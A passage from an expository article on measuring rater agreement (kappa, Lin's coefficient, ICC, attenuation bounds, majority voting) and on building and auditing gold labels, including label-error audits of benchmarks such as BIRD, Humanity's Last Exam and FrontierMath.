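| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.80 |
| Lin's concordance coefficient | 0.80 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.83 |
| Average error | −1 point |

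Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is 1 for any upward-sloping line, so a rater who gave every item half its gold score would still get a 1. It suits questions about ranking but can't show whether the scores themselves are right.

**Weighted kappa** gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}$$

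*O<sub>ij</sub>* is the observed share of items that received score *i* from one side and *j* from the other, *E<sub>ij</sub>* is the share expected by chance, and *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the penalty for that disagreement. Linear weights use the distance between the scores and quadratic weights use its square. Quadratic weights penalize small errors especially lightly, even when a rater makes them on every item. The harsh marker gets 0.44 with linear weights and 0.80 with quadratic weights, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the researchers report which weights they used.

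**Lin's concordance coefficient**, introduced in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989), measures how closely pairs of scores follow the line on which both scores are equal:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\,r\,s_x s_y}{(m_x-m_y)^2 + s_x^2 + s_y^2}$$

Here *r* is the Pearson correlation, and *m* and *s*² are the mean and variance of each set. Both sets in the example have a variance of 2 and their means differ by 1, so the coefficient is 4 / (1 + 2 + 2) = 0.80. As *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient and the Mean Square* (2019) explains, the coefficient equals the correlation multiplied by a penalty for differences in mean and spread. A rater with some random scatter and no harshness could also score 0.80, so the coefficient alone can't show which problem a rater has.

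The coefficient also depends on the range of the items. For the same harsh marker, who is always exactly one point too low, it falls to 0.57 when the essays are all worth 2, 3 or 4 and rises to 0.94 when they run from 1 to 10. *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* (2026), a review, describes a dispute over this. Critics argued that correlation-based measures are unsuitable for assessing agreement. They recommended the Bland–Altman approach, which plots the difference between each pair of scores and reports the average difference and the range that contains most of the differences (the limits of agreement). Lin and Chinchilli replied that the coefficient ought to reflect the range, because agreement over a narrow range is weak evidence of agreement over a wider one. They also advised using it together with plots and limits of agreement. Their reply is reasonable for a study with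 a fixed range of items, but it means that we can't use this coefficient alone to compare two raters who marked different batches.

### Intraclass correlation and the standard error of measurement

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, divides the variance in scores into differences between items (σ²<sub>item</sub>), differences in raters' overall harshness (σ²<sub>rater</sub>) and leftover error (σ²<sub>error</sub>). The consistency form ignores harshness:

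$$ICC_{consistency} = \frac{\sigma^2_{item}}{\sigma^2_{item}+\sigma^2_{error}}$$

The absolute-agreement form counts it as error:

$$ICC_{agreement} = \frac{\sigma^2_{item}}{\sigma^2_{item}+\sigma^2_{rater}+\sigma^2_{error}}$$

Consistency is enough when a project only needs to rank items and the same raters score all of them. The project needs absolute agreement if different raters score different items or a fixed pass mark applies, because an item's result then depends on which rater scores it.

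James lists six common versions of the ICC, which also differ in whether they describe one rater's scores or the average of several. This choice can change the figure a lot. If a single rater's reliability is 0.50, the average of five similar raters with independent errors has a reliability of 0.83, but that higher figure is not evidence that any one of them is reliable. Like Lin's coefficient, the ICC rises when the items are more varied.

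The **standard error of measurement** expresses random error in the units of the scale:

$$SEM = SD\sqrt{1-\text{reliability}}$$

If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a reliability of 0.84, the standard error of measurement is 0.6 points. On a less varied batch, the same rater's scores might have a standard deviation of 0.85 and a reliability of only 0.50, but the standard error would still be 0.6. The standard error is therefore more useful than the ICC for comparing batches. When a rater scores the same items twice, a project can estimate the standard error by taking the difference between each item's two scores and dividing the standard deviation of those differences by √2.

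When the standard error of measurement is calculated from a consistency coefficient, a marker who is always harsh by the same amount has a standard error of zero, because the statistic leaves out systematic error. A single figure can also hide scores that are steady at the ends of the scale and erratic in the middle.

### Choosing a statistic for the comparison

| Rater compared with | Categories | Numerical scores |
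|---|---|---|
| Their own earlier answers | Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa, with label counts for both rounds | Standard error of measurement and average change |
| Peers | Krippendorff's alpha and agreement on each label | Absolute-agreement ICC, or consistency ICC if only the ranking matters |
| Gold labels | Accuracy on each gold label | Average error, typical size of error and Lin's coefficient |

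For self-agreement, the label counts show whether a rater has become stricter or more lenient. Kappa alone can fail to show this, since a shift in one direction may raise it. A consistency ICC is unaffected by a uniform shift in scores.

Alpha treats all raters equally, which is an advantage among peers because nobody's answers are the standard. It is a drawback with gold labels, because missing a true "no" is a different error from marking a true "yes" as "no". If the second set of labels in the mostly-yes project were gold labels, the rater would have caught only 2 of the 7 true "no" items while getting 88 of the 93 "yes" items right. Kappa would be the same if the rater's labels and the gold labels were swapped. A project looking for rare harmful answers should directly report how many of them the rater misses.

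### Verbal bands and confidence intervals

Researchers often translate coefficients into words. Landis and Koch's widely used scale calls a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a guide.

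The label given to a level of agreement depends on the coefficient. The manual for the statistics program MedCalc gives a scale by McBride on which any concordance below 0.90 is "poor". For the same five essays, the harsh marker's 0.80 is "poor" as a concordance coefficient and "substantial" as a quadratic weighted kappa. In the personality disorder study, one pair of raters had "moderate" agreement by kappa and "substantial" agreement by AC1, because the study applied Landis and Koch's bands to both. Vach and Gerke reject that practice, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

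Artstein reports that computational linguists, following Krippendorff, have largely settled on 0.8 as the threshold for reliable annotation. This threshold is also a convention, and a project may need higher agreement if it makes an important decision from a single rating, or lower agreement if it can average many.

A band is even less informative when the coefficient comes from a small sample. In the balanced project, where kappa is 0.80 on 100 items, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.68 to 0.92. With the same proportions on 20 items, the interval runs from about 0.54 to the maximum of 1, covering three of Landis and Koch's bands. In the mostly-yes project, it runs from about −0.09 to 0.56 even with 100 items, because the estimate depends heavily on a few "no" answers. For weighted kappa, Cicchetti and Fleiss found in *Comparison of the Null Distributions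 of Weighted Kappa and the C Ordinal* that the statistical test needs at least 20 to 100 items, depending on the number of points on the scale.

Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that a variance formula widely used for Fleiss's kappa, including in SPSS, is invalid for confidence intervals. A common alternative is to draw many random samples from the rated items, with replacement, and recalculate the coefficient for each one.

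That method shows how much the result depends on the choice of items, but not how much it depends on the choice of raters. Artstein notes that resampling raters would pair some of them with themselves, and suggests calculating agreement for every subgroup of raters instead. In one study with five raters, overall alpha was 0.708, but for individual pairs it ranged from 0.593 to 0.801. One rater disagreed with the others more than they disagreed among themselves, though Artstein points out that this doesn't make that rater worse.

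### What researchers report

James's guide recommends reporting the agreement coefficient along with a confidence interval, the rater design, missing data and how common each label is. It also recommends including evidence of validity, such as examples of ambiguous cases or comparisons with an external reference, but few papers report close to all of this.

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, examined how language-processing papers from 2023 to 2025 report human evaluations of longer AI-written texts. They read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in full and used a language model to help analyse the rest of a collection of 1,891. Of the papers they read in full, 46% gave a figure for agreement between raters and 17% gave the number of items it was based on. Fewer than 10% reported a standard deviation, standard error or confidence interval for the human ratings.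 None used a power analysis, a calculation of how many items a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

Studies were typically small, with a median of three raters and 170 items among the papers that gave those numbers. Mei and colleagues gave papers credit for any information, however little, so reporting is probably worse than they found. They don't always treat a missing agreement figure as a fault, because raters who settle each item by discussion may have no independent labels to compare.

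Some quality checks can make agreement figures misleading. Mei and colleagues mention projects that keep only the items on which all raters agreed. This removes the hard cases and guarantees perfect agreement on the remaining items. A project that filters its data this way should report the agreement measured before filtering.

Agreement figures are easy to misreport, and Mei and colleagues' paper contains two conflicting sets. They compared three raters with the lead authors' consensus on five papers. For yes/no questions, their methods section gives 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.51, but the template paragraph they offer other researchers gives 73% and 0.54. For multiple-choice questions, kappa is 0.46 to 0.52 in one place and 0.25 to 0.3 in the other. If researchers published each rater's labels, readers could recalculate such figures or use a different coefficient.

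## What consistency does and does not imply about accuracy

Even a correctly calculated agreement figure doesn't measure a rater's accuracy, but it does narrow the range of possible values. A very inconsistent rater can't be very accurate, while a perfectly consistent one may be right about everything or wrong about everything. The limits follow from some short algebra.

### The attenuation limit

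A numerical rating *X* has two parts. *T* is the average score the rater would give the item over many fresh readings, including any habitual harshness, and *E* is random error. The criterion *Y*, which is whatever the ratings ought to match, splits the same way into a stable part *U* and an error *F*:

$$X = T + E, \qquad Y = U + F$$

Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from the stable part, so *r<sub>X</sub>* = Var(*T*)/Var(*X*). If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the stable parts, they spread the scores out but add nothing to the covariance of *X* and *Y*. The correlation between ratings and criterion is therefore

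$$\rho_{XY} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T,U)}{SD_X\,SD_Y} = \rho_{TU}\sqrt{r_X\,r_Y}$$

The correlation between ratings and a criterion can't exceed √(*r<sub>X</sub>r<sub>Y</sub>*), the square root of the product of their reliabilities, because the correlation between their true scores, *ρ<sub>TU</sub>*, can't exceed 1. The psychologist Charles Spearman published the formula for this shrinkage, called attenuation, in 1904. Ratings with a reliability of 0.64 can correlate at most 0.80 with a perfectly measured criterion, and at most 0.72 with a criterion whose own reliability is 0.81.

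Reliability limits how strongly two sets of scores can correlate, but it doesn't guarantee any minimum correlation. SummEval's two panels were reliable enough for their average coherence scores to correlate at up to 0.81, yet those scores were almost uncorrelated. Even a correlation at that maximum wouldn't prove that the scores were right, because correlation stays the same when a panel scores every summary too low by the same amount.

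The ceiling also depends on the errors being unrelated. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, show that shared errors can push a correlation up or down. Their examples come from biochemistry, where a mistake in preparing a sample can affect every substance measured in it. Suppose a rater and the person who set the gold scores each have a reliability of 0.50, so the formula caps their correlation at 0.50. If half of each one's error variance comes from a common source, such as a model's answer that both have seen, the correlation can reach 0.75.

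Researchers often rearrange the formula, dividing an observed correlation by √(*r<sub>X</sub>r<sub>Y</sub>*) to estimate what it would be without random error. Unofficial Google Data Science describes a version for two groups of raters, such as experts and generalists. This version divides the chance-corrected agreement between the groups by the product of the square roots of the agreement within each group. A low result suggests that the groups disagree for reasons beyond carelessness.

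A correlation corrected for unreliability depends heavily on the reliability estimates used. *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?*, a review of attractiveness ratings, found an average correlation of 0.70 between ratings of static and moving images. Correcting it with a reliability of 0.73 for both kinds of rating gives 0.96, while using 0.84, a figure from another study, gives 0.83. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ran from 0.38 to an impossible 1.72. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the reliabilities, which the standard interval ignores. If a project has only a few dozen repeated items, its corrected correlation is a rough indication at best.

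### Bounds for yes-or-no judgements

There is a similar limit for a rater who chooses between two labels. Suppose the rater answers item *i* correctly with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*. Accuracy *a* is the mean of these probabilities. The rater repeats an answer by being right both times or wrong both times, so self-agreement *s* is the mean of

$$p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

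The mean of (*p<sub>i</sub>* − ½)² is therefore (2*s* − 1)/4. The square of a mean is never larger than the mean of the squares, so (*a* − ½)² can't exceed (2*s* − 1)/4 either. For any *s* of at least 0.5, this gives

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{2s-1}}{2} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2s-1}}{2}$$

| Self-agreement | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 28% | 72% |
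| 74.2% | 15% | 85% |
| 90% | 5% | 95% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

The range of possible accuracy widens as self-agreement rises. A rater who repeats only half their answers must be guessing, so their accuracy is 50%. The 74.2% self-agreement that Abercrombie and colleagues measured is compatible with any accuracy from about 15% to 85%, and perfect self-agreement is compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

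A project can use the formula to reject raters, but not to accept them. A rater who is right 90% of the time must repeat at least 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of their answers. A project that needs 90% accuracy can therefore reject a rater whose self-agreement is clearly below 82%, even without gold labels.

The bounds assume two options and, for a given item, a second answer independent of the first. With three options, the lower bound can fall to zero, because a rater who switches between two wrong labels can agree with themselves 74.2% of the time and never be right. The upper bound barely changes, to about 86%. Two of Abercrombie and colleagues' four tasks had three labels, so the bounds for their overall figure are only illustrative.

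Memory breaks the independence assumption. If a rater would repeat 70% of their answers on a fresh reading, their accuracy is at most 82%. But if remembering earlier answers raises their measured self-agreement to 82%, the ceiling on their accuracy will appear to be 90%. Learning can also break the assumption, by lowering self-agreement. Someone who got everything wrong in the first round and everything right in the second would have a self-agreement of zero, and the formula doesn't work for that value.

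### Bias, variance and averaging

For numerical scores, statisticians often measure accuracy by the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth. If a rater's score is the true score plus a constant bias *b* and a random error *e* with mean zero and variance σ², then

$$MSE = E[(b+e)^2] = b^2 + 2b\,E[e] + E[e^2] = b^2 + \sigma^2$$

Self-agreement depends on the variance and leaves out the bias. Take a noisy marker who has no bias but whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and a biased marker who always scores exactly 2 points too low. Both have a mean squared error of 4 on a single reading. Only the noisy marker's error shrinks when a project averages several independent readings:

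| Readings averaged | Noisy marker's mean squared error | Biased marker's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 4 |

The biased marker isn't always the worse hire, though. Unofficial Google Data Science gives the example of a home scale that is found to be 5 pounds off during a visit to the doctor. The owner can then adjust every later reading by that amount. A project with a few gold scores can adjust a uniformly harsh marker's scores in the same way, which leaves no error. Correction is harder when the bias depends on the item. If a rater misses only deadpan sarcasm, the labels that need correcting are on the very posts the rater can't identify as sarcastic.

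Hiring more raters has the same limitation as asking one rater more often. Suppose sixteen raters are each as noisy as the marker above, but their errors correlate at 0.25 because they trained together. The mean squared error of their average is then 4 × (0.25 + 0.75/16), or about 1.2, and adding more such raters could not bring it below 1.

Majority votes work similarly. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

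$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

If three raters are each 80% accurate and make errors independently, their majority vote is 89.6% accurate. If they share every error, the majority vote stays at 80% accuracy, even if more raters with the same errors join the panel. These raters also agree on every item, so the panel with higher agreement is less accurate.

Majority voting can lose most of this benefit even when raters don't copy each other. Suppose 80% of the posts in a collection are plain and 20% are sarcastic, and each of three raters labels 95% of the plain posts correctly but only 20% of the sarcastic ones. Each rater is right 80% of the time overall, and the majority is right only 81.5% of the time, even if the raters' mistakes on each post are independent. The majority gets 99% of the plain posts right but only 10% of the sarcastic ones, about half as many as a single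 rater. Voting helps on items that a typical rater gets right more often than not and hurts on the rest.

### Narrowing the rubric

Projects with low agreement usually tighten the instructions. This often helps, particularly if the old instructions were vague, but it can also change what raters measure. By the attenuation formula, when the criterion is error-free, the validity of a single rating (its correlation with the quality it is meant to capture) is

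$$\text{validity} = \rho_{TU}\sqrt{r_X}$$

Suppose that essay markers follow a rubric covering argument, evidence and style. Their reliability is 0.64, and their stable scores correlate with essay quality at 0.95. The validity of a single score is 0.95 times the square root of the reliability, or 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. Now suppose that the markers score by word count instead. Reliability rises to 1.00, but if length correlates with quality at 0.60, validity falls to 0.60. The switch would raise validity only if length correlated with quality at more than 0.76.

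Word counts can correlate strongly with human essay scores. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) compares human scores on 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, a collection of student writing, with scores from 18 language models. The human scores correlated with essay length at 0.73, but with the typical model's scores at only 0.53. A program that only counted words would have ranked these essays more like the human raters than most of the models did, and would have given each essay the same score every time. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found a similar correlation, 0.71, between length and human scores on the same collection.

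Students with more to say also write more, so these correlations don't show that the raters rewarded length for its own sake. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) illustrates the problem with six AI judges that scored answers written by other AI models. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher, with a median correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 for each judge. But two families of writer models had nearly equal mean scores, 0.875 and 0.868, even though the first averaged around 230 characters per answer and the second around 520. The judges were apparently rewarding answers that covered more of the rubric, which tended to be longer. This doesn't establish what the human essay markers were rewarding, but a similar comparison of terse and wordy writers could help answer that question.

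Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* that researchers who code texts respond to difficult cases by narrowing the instructions until coders agree, "buying reliability at the cost of validity". For example, a politician may deliberately choose a phrase that two audiences will understand differently. If the codebook requires one reading, the coders will agree, but the data will not record the ambiguity.

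Examiners can also gain reliability by changing the task. According to *(Re)Articulating Writing Assessment*, critics were attacking essay tests as unreliable by 1912. The College Board, which runs American university entrance tests, dropped them in 1941 under wartime pressure to process students. More reliable methods of scoring essays arrived in the 1960s and early 1970s. An examiner who wants to know whether students can write has good reason to try improving the marking before giving up the essay.

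### The attenuation paradox

In test theory, validity can fall as reliability rises, even if the questions keep measuring the same ability. The psychologist Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954. Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, credits Harold Gulliksen with discovering it in 1945 and Ledyard Tucker with the fullest early analysis a year later.

A test might give high jumpers 100 attempts at a single bar. If each jumper always reaches the same height, each one clears the bar 100 times or never. The test is perfectly reliable, but it can't separate a good jumper from a champion if both can clear the bar. If their jumps vary a little, the champion clears the bar more often than the good jumper, and the count gives some indication of how high each can jump.

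A test made of equally difficult questions works the same way. Tucker (1946), in *Maximum Validity of a Test with Equivalent Items*, assumed that ability follows a normal distribution and that the chance of a correct answer rises smoothly with ability. Under those assumptions, and with questions that half the test-takers get right, a 100-question test gives these figures:

| Correlation between questions | Reliability of total score | Ceiling from the attenuation limit | Actual correlation with ability |
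|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

As the questions become more correlated with one another, the ceiling keeps rising, but the actual correlation peaks and then falls. Tucker found that the peak comes when the correlation between questions is below 0.3.

The paradox has limited practical importance. In *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, Lord (1954) replied that an ordinary correlation is the wrong measure here because scores and ability are no longer linearly related. With a curvilinear measure, the paradox shrinks but doesn't disappear, and Lord thought people greatly exaggerated how often it occurs in real tests. The total score in the second row also has a reliability of 0.96, so the paradox doesn't justify unreliable totals. According to Engelhard's *Reactions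 to the Attenuation Paradox*, Tucker still considered it safer for questions to be too reliable than not reliable enough.

If 100 raters all apply exactly the same threshold for "offensive", every post gets either 0 or 100 votes. If their thresholds differ, the number of votes shows roughly how offensive the post is. Training everyone to use one threshold makes sense when a project needs a yes-or-no decision, but it discards information that would help rank posts by severity.

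### Can unreliable ratings be valid?

The common argument that reliability comes first, because unreliable ratings can't be valid, is largely correct for a single rating. A score with zero reliability can't correlate with anything except through shared errors, and a rater who flips a coin is right half the time on yes-or-no questions. But validity declines gradually as reliability falls. A reliability of 0.36, which most researchers would call unacceptable, still permits a correlation with the truth as high as 0.60.

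The reply is much weaker for averages. If one rating has a reliability of *r*, the average of *n* ratings with independent errors has a reliability of

$$r_n = \frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

With *r* = 0.20, a single rating can correlate with the truth at 0.45 at most. The average of twenty such ratings has a reliability of 0.83 and can correlate with the truth at 0.91 at most. A project that can afford twenty ratings per item may do better with cheap, inconsistent raters than with two consistent raters who share a bias.

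Low reliability also doesn't always mean large errors, since reliability coefficients fall when the items are very similar. A low coefficient on a batch of nearly identical essays matters if the aim is to rank them, but may be harmless if the aim is to decide whether they all pass.

Baden and colleagues object more fundamentally that disagreement may correctly describe the text. Suppose that 60% of readers take a joke as mockery and 40% don't. Two readers picked at random agree only 52% of the time, which is close to chance. But if another panel of 100 reads the joke, the share who take it as mockery will usually be within about 10 points of 60%. The split is fairly repeatable even though the individual labels are unreliable. Baden and colleagues call this valid disagreement and distinguish it from coding that nobody can replicate.

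However, a split that recurs across panels can still reflect a mistake. If 60% of every panel misses a writer's sarcasm, repeating the study will only produce the same 60% again.

Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, argues that whether validity requires reliability depends on what "reliability" means. If it means a particular coefficient, such as the correlation between raters, validity is possible without it. But if it means that the evidence is credible enough for the intended conclusion, validity requires it, because a conclusion based on untrustworthy evidence may be correct only by coincidence.

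## Making gold labels and checking that they are right

A measured accuracy of 90% means a rater matched 90% of the gold labels. Whether the rater was right depends on where those labels came from. Projects usually get them from later outcomes, documented evidence, experts who resolve their disagreements, or a majority vote.

A later outcome can show whether a judgement was right without relying on anyone else's opinion. For example, a biopsy can show whether a radiologist was right to call a shadow on a scan a tumour. But outcomes arrive late, and often only for some items. Doctors rarely take biopsies from patients whose scans looked clear, so a gold set based on biopsies will leave out most of the tumours that radiologists missed. The outcome may also be a proxy for the real target, as when arrests are used to measure reoffending.

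Documented evidence, such as the writers' own labels and explanations in *iSarcasm* or a database that raters can query, is often available sooner, but somebody still has to read it correctly. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from BIRD, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can turn questions into database queries. One question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. The gold query uses a column that also counts kindergarten, because the annotators misunderstood the term "K-12".

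When there is no outcome or document to check a label against, projects rely on people. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Among the papers that had to merge several labels into one, 34% used a majority vote, 14% had someone, often an expert, go through the items and choose, and 46% didn't make their method clear. Voting is cheaper than expert adjudication, but it can't correct a mistake that most raters make. Experts can correct such a mistake if at least one of them knows better and the others listen.

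### Expert adjudication, step by step

McClellan, in *What It Looks Like*, describes how to produce gold scores for videos of classroom teaching. School systems use the scored videos to train and test the people who observe teachers. Each expert first scores a video alone, using a rubric. The experts then discuss their scores, often in pairs, until they agree. They note the moments in the video that support the score, and write down why the teaching earned that score rather than a higher or lower one. A group may need three days of training before it starts, and two dozen part-time experts could take a year to cover one rubric.

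The experts label independently at first so that one person's mistake doesn't spread to the others. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) describes a study by Nahum and colleagues in which two experts judged whether texts were factually consistent. They saw the items in random order, without the existing labels or the AI models' answers. Experts who work alone can still make the same errors. If two of them learned the rubric from the same trainer, they may misread it in the same way, and they won't discuss the items on which they agree. Nahum's experts also reviewed only the items where a group of AI models disagreed with the original label, so they could not correct errors that the models shared.

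Each expert should also write down their reasons before hearing anyone else's. This exposes guesses and gives later reviewers something to check, but a wrong answer can come with a convincing reason. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found an example in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions. The question was about a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the second model would accept a piece if the two models were identical. The official answer was less than 100%, and the reason given was that the hardware does the arithmetic slightly differently for drafting and checking. That may happen on real machines, but the question was about the algorithm in theory, for which the answer is exactly 100%.

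Next, the experts compare their answers. In Nahum's study, chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.486 to 0.851 after discussion. Thomas and colleagues take this as a sign of better labels, but as in SummEval's second round, some of the rise may have come from one expert deferring to the other. McClellan advises the discussion leader to settle disputes by going back to the rubric, not by giving a ruling. A project can also record who changed their answer and why, then ask another expert to judge a sample of those items without seeing the result.

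Some disagreements will remain, and the project should record them. Klie and colleagues recommend publishing the individual labels along with the final one, since otherwise a 2–1 vote looks the same as a unanimous one. In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) criticise education papers that say only that raters discussed their differences until kappa reached 0.80. Such a sentence can hide forced agreement on items that experts could reasonably read in more than one way.

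Recording dissent does little good if the disputed items are then left out. Zhai and colleagues set aside 689 HLE questions they couldn't settle, and noted the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist needed. Among the questions that failed their first check, reviewers were unsure about roughly two-thirds or more of the problem statements in physics, engineering and the humanities, but fewer than 8% of those in mathematics and biology. A test built only from settled questions would therefore contain too few from physics, engineering and the humanities.

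### What wrong gold labels do to a rater's score

Suppose that 5% of the gold labels in a pool of yes-or-no items are wrong. A perfect rater disagrees with every wrong label and so scores 95%. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, describes a real case in which wrong answer keys limit the achievable score on the benchmark ArabicMMLU to about 96%.

An imperfect rater matches the gold label when both are right or both are wrong. If the rater's true accuracy is *a*, the share of wrong gold labels is *g* and the two kinds of error are independent, measured accuracy is

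$$m = a(1-g) + (1-a)g$$

For a rater who is truly 92% accurate, this gives 0.92 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.05, or 87.8%.

A rater who is only 90% accurate would score 95% against the gold labels if their mistakes included every mistake in those labels. They would match the gold labels on the 90% of items they get right and on the 5% that both get wrong. The last column below shows how often each rater would reach 90% on a test of 100 items drawn at random from the pool.

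| Rater | True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Chance of scoring at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 95% | 99% |
| Makes errors independent of the gold errors | 92% | 87.8% | 31% |
| Shares every gold error | 90% | 95% | 99% |

If the cut score (the lowest passing score) is 90%, the worse rater will almost always pass and the better one will usually fail.

A project that knows its gold error rate might try to correct for it by solving the equation for true accuracy:

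$$a = \frac{m-g}{1-2g}$$

This correctly turns 87.8% back into 92%. But it turns the other rater's 95% into 100%, because that rater's errors aren't independent of the gold errors. Without assuming independence, the project can only say that true accuracy lies within 5 points of measured accuracy. That puts the first rater between 82.8% and 92.8%, and the second between 90% and 100%. With 5% of gold labels wrong, any two raters whose scores are less than 10 points apart could be ranked in the wrong order.

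Raters can pick up errors in the gold labels without cheating, by learning from the same trainer as the experts or by practising with feedback based on the faulty labels. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found what may be a similar problem in a reward model, a model trained to score other models' answers. On items they had identified as mislabelled, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched the wrong label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. The items may have been in its training data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but its answers alone can't show which.

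### Audits of benchmark answers

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They used a statistical method to flag suspicious labels, then had five crowdworkers review each flagged label, or a random sample of them in the two largest sets. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five accepted it, and about half of the flagged labels were wrong by this rule. The estimated error rate averaged 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% for QuickDraw (doodles), and was 5.8% for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Northcutt and colleagues call these minimum estimates because nobody reviewed the labels that the method did not flag. The reviewers also made mistakes, sometimes even when all five agreed on a correction.

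Correcting the labels in ImageNet didn't change the ranking of models. But on the mislabelled images, larger models matched more of the wrong labels than smaller models did, and fewer of the corrected ones. In a dataset with more errors, using the original labels could therefore lead to choosing the wrong model.

Published error rates can be far too low. According to Klie and colleagues, the creators of TACRED, a dataset about relationships mentioned in text, inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. A later team inspected the whole dataset and found that 23.9% were. Klie and colleagues cite this gap as a reason to inspect larger samples. They recommend at least 500 items; the median in the papers they reviewed was 200. That is good general advice, but sample size can't explain this gap, because the margin of error around 6.7% is only about 3 points with 300 random items. More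 likely, the first inspectors accepted labels that the later team rejected, or their sample wasn't representative.

Audits published in 2026 found much higher error rates in harder benchmarks. Jin and colleagues used an AI agent to flag problems in two sets of database queries, and SQL experts then ruled on each one and looked for similar cases. For HLE, Zhai and colleagues combined reviews by outside experts with repeated attempts by AI models, and left the final decision to their own experts. In May, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics. The corrected version followed in June and is described on its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page.

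| Benchmark | Items audited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD Mini-Dev | 498 | 52.8% contained an error |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 121 | 62.8% contained an error |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 668 stood, 1,143 repaired, 689 unresolved |
| FrontierMath | 350 | 135 corrected and 12 removed, or 42% in all |

Some of these rates include problems other than wrong answers. Jin and colleagues also count ambiguous questions as errors, and some of the HLE repairs changed only the worked solution. Still, many of the answers were wrong, even though experts had been involved from the start. Mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, and BIRD's creators used double-blind annotation followed by expert review. The Spider 2.0 team corrected 45% of its examples in a first round of checks and only 5% in a second, but the second figure is weak evidence that few errors were left, because the second round probably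 missed many of the same errors as the first.

The errors also changed which systems looked best. Jin and colleagues corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and rescored 16 systems, and some moved by as many as nine places. CHESS rose from seventh place to first, and its score increased from 62% to 81%. On HLE, the corrections raised AI models' scores by 7 to 10 points on average. This increase isn't independent proof that the corrections are right, because AI models had helped to check and suggest them.

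Five of the creators of *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging whether AI agents acted safely, checked all of its contents before release. They changed only 5 of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts but corrected 165 of the more detailed labels, such as the source of the risk. A benchmark's labels may therefore be good enough for one purpose but not another. The reviewers revised a label only when they found it inadequately supported, so some borderline errors may remain.

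### Using AI models to find suspicious labels

Because checking every label by hand is expensive, auditors often use AI models to decide which ones to check first. Land and Bikel collected 114 models' answers to about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. They used item response theory, which relates a test-taker's ability, θ, to the probability of matching the gold label:

$$P = c + (d-c)\,\sigma(a(\theta-b))$$

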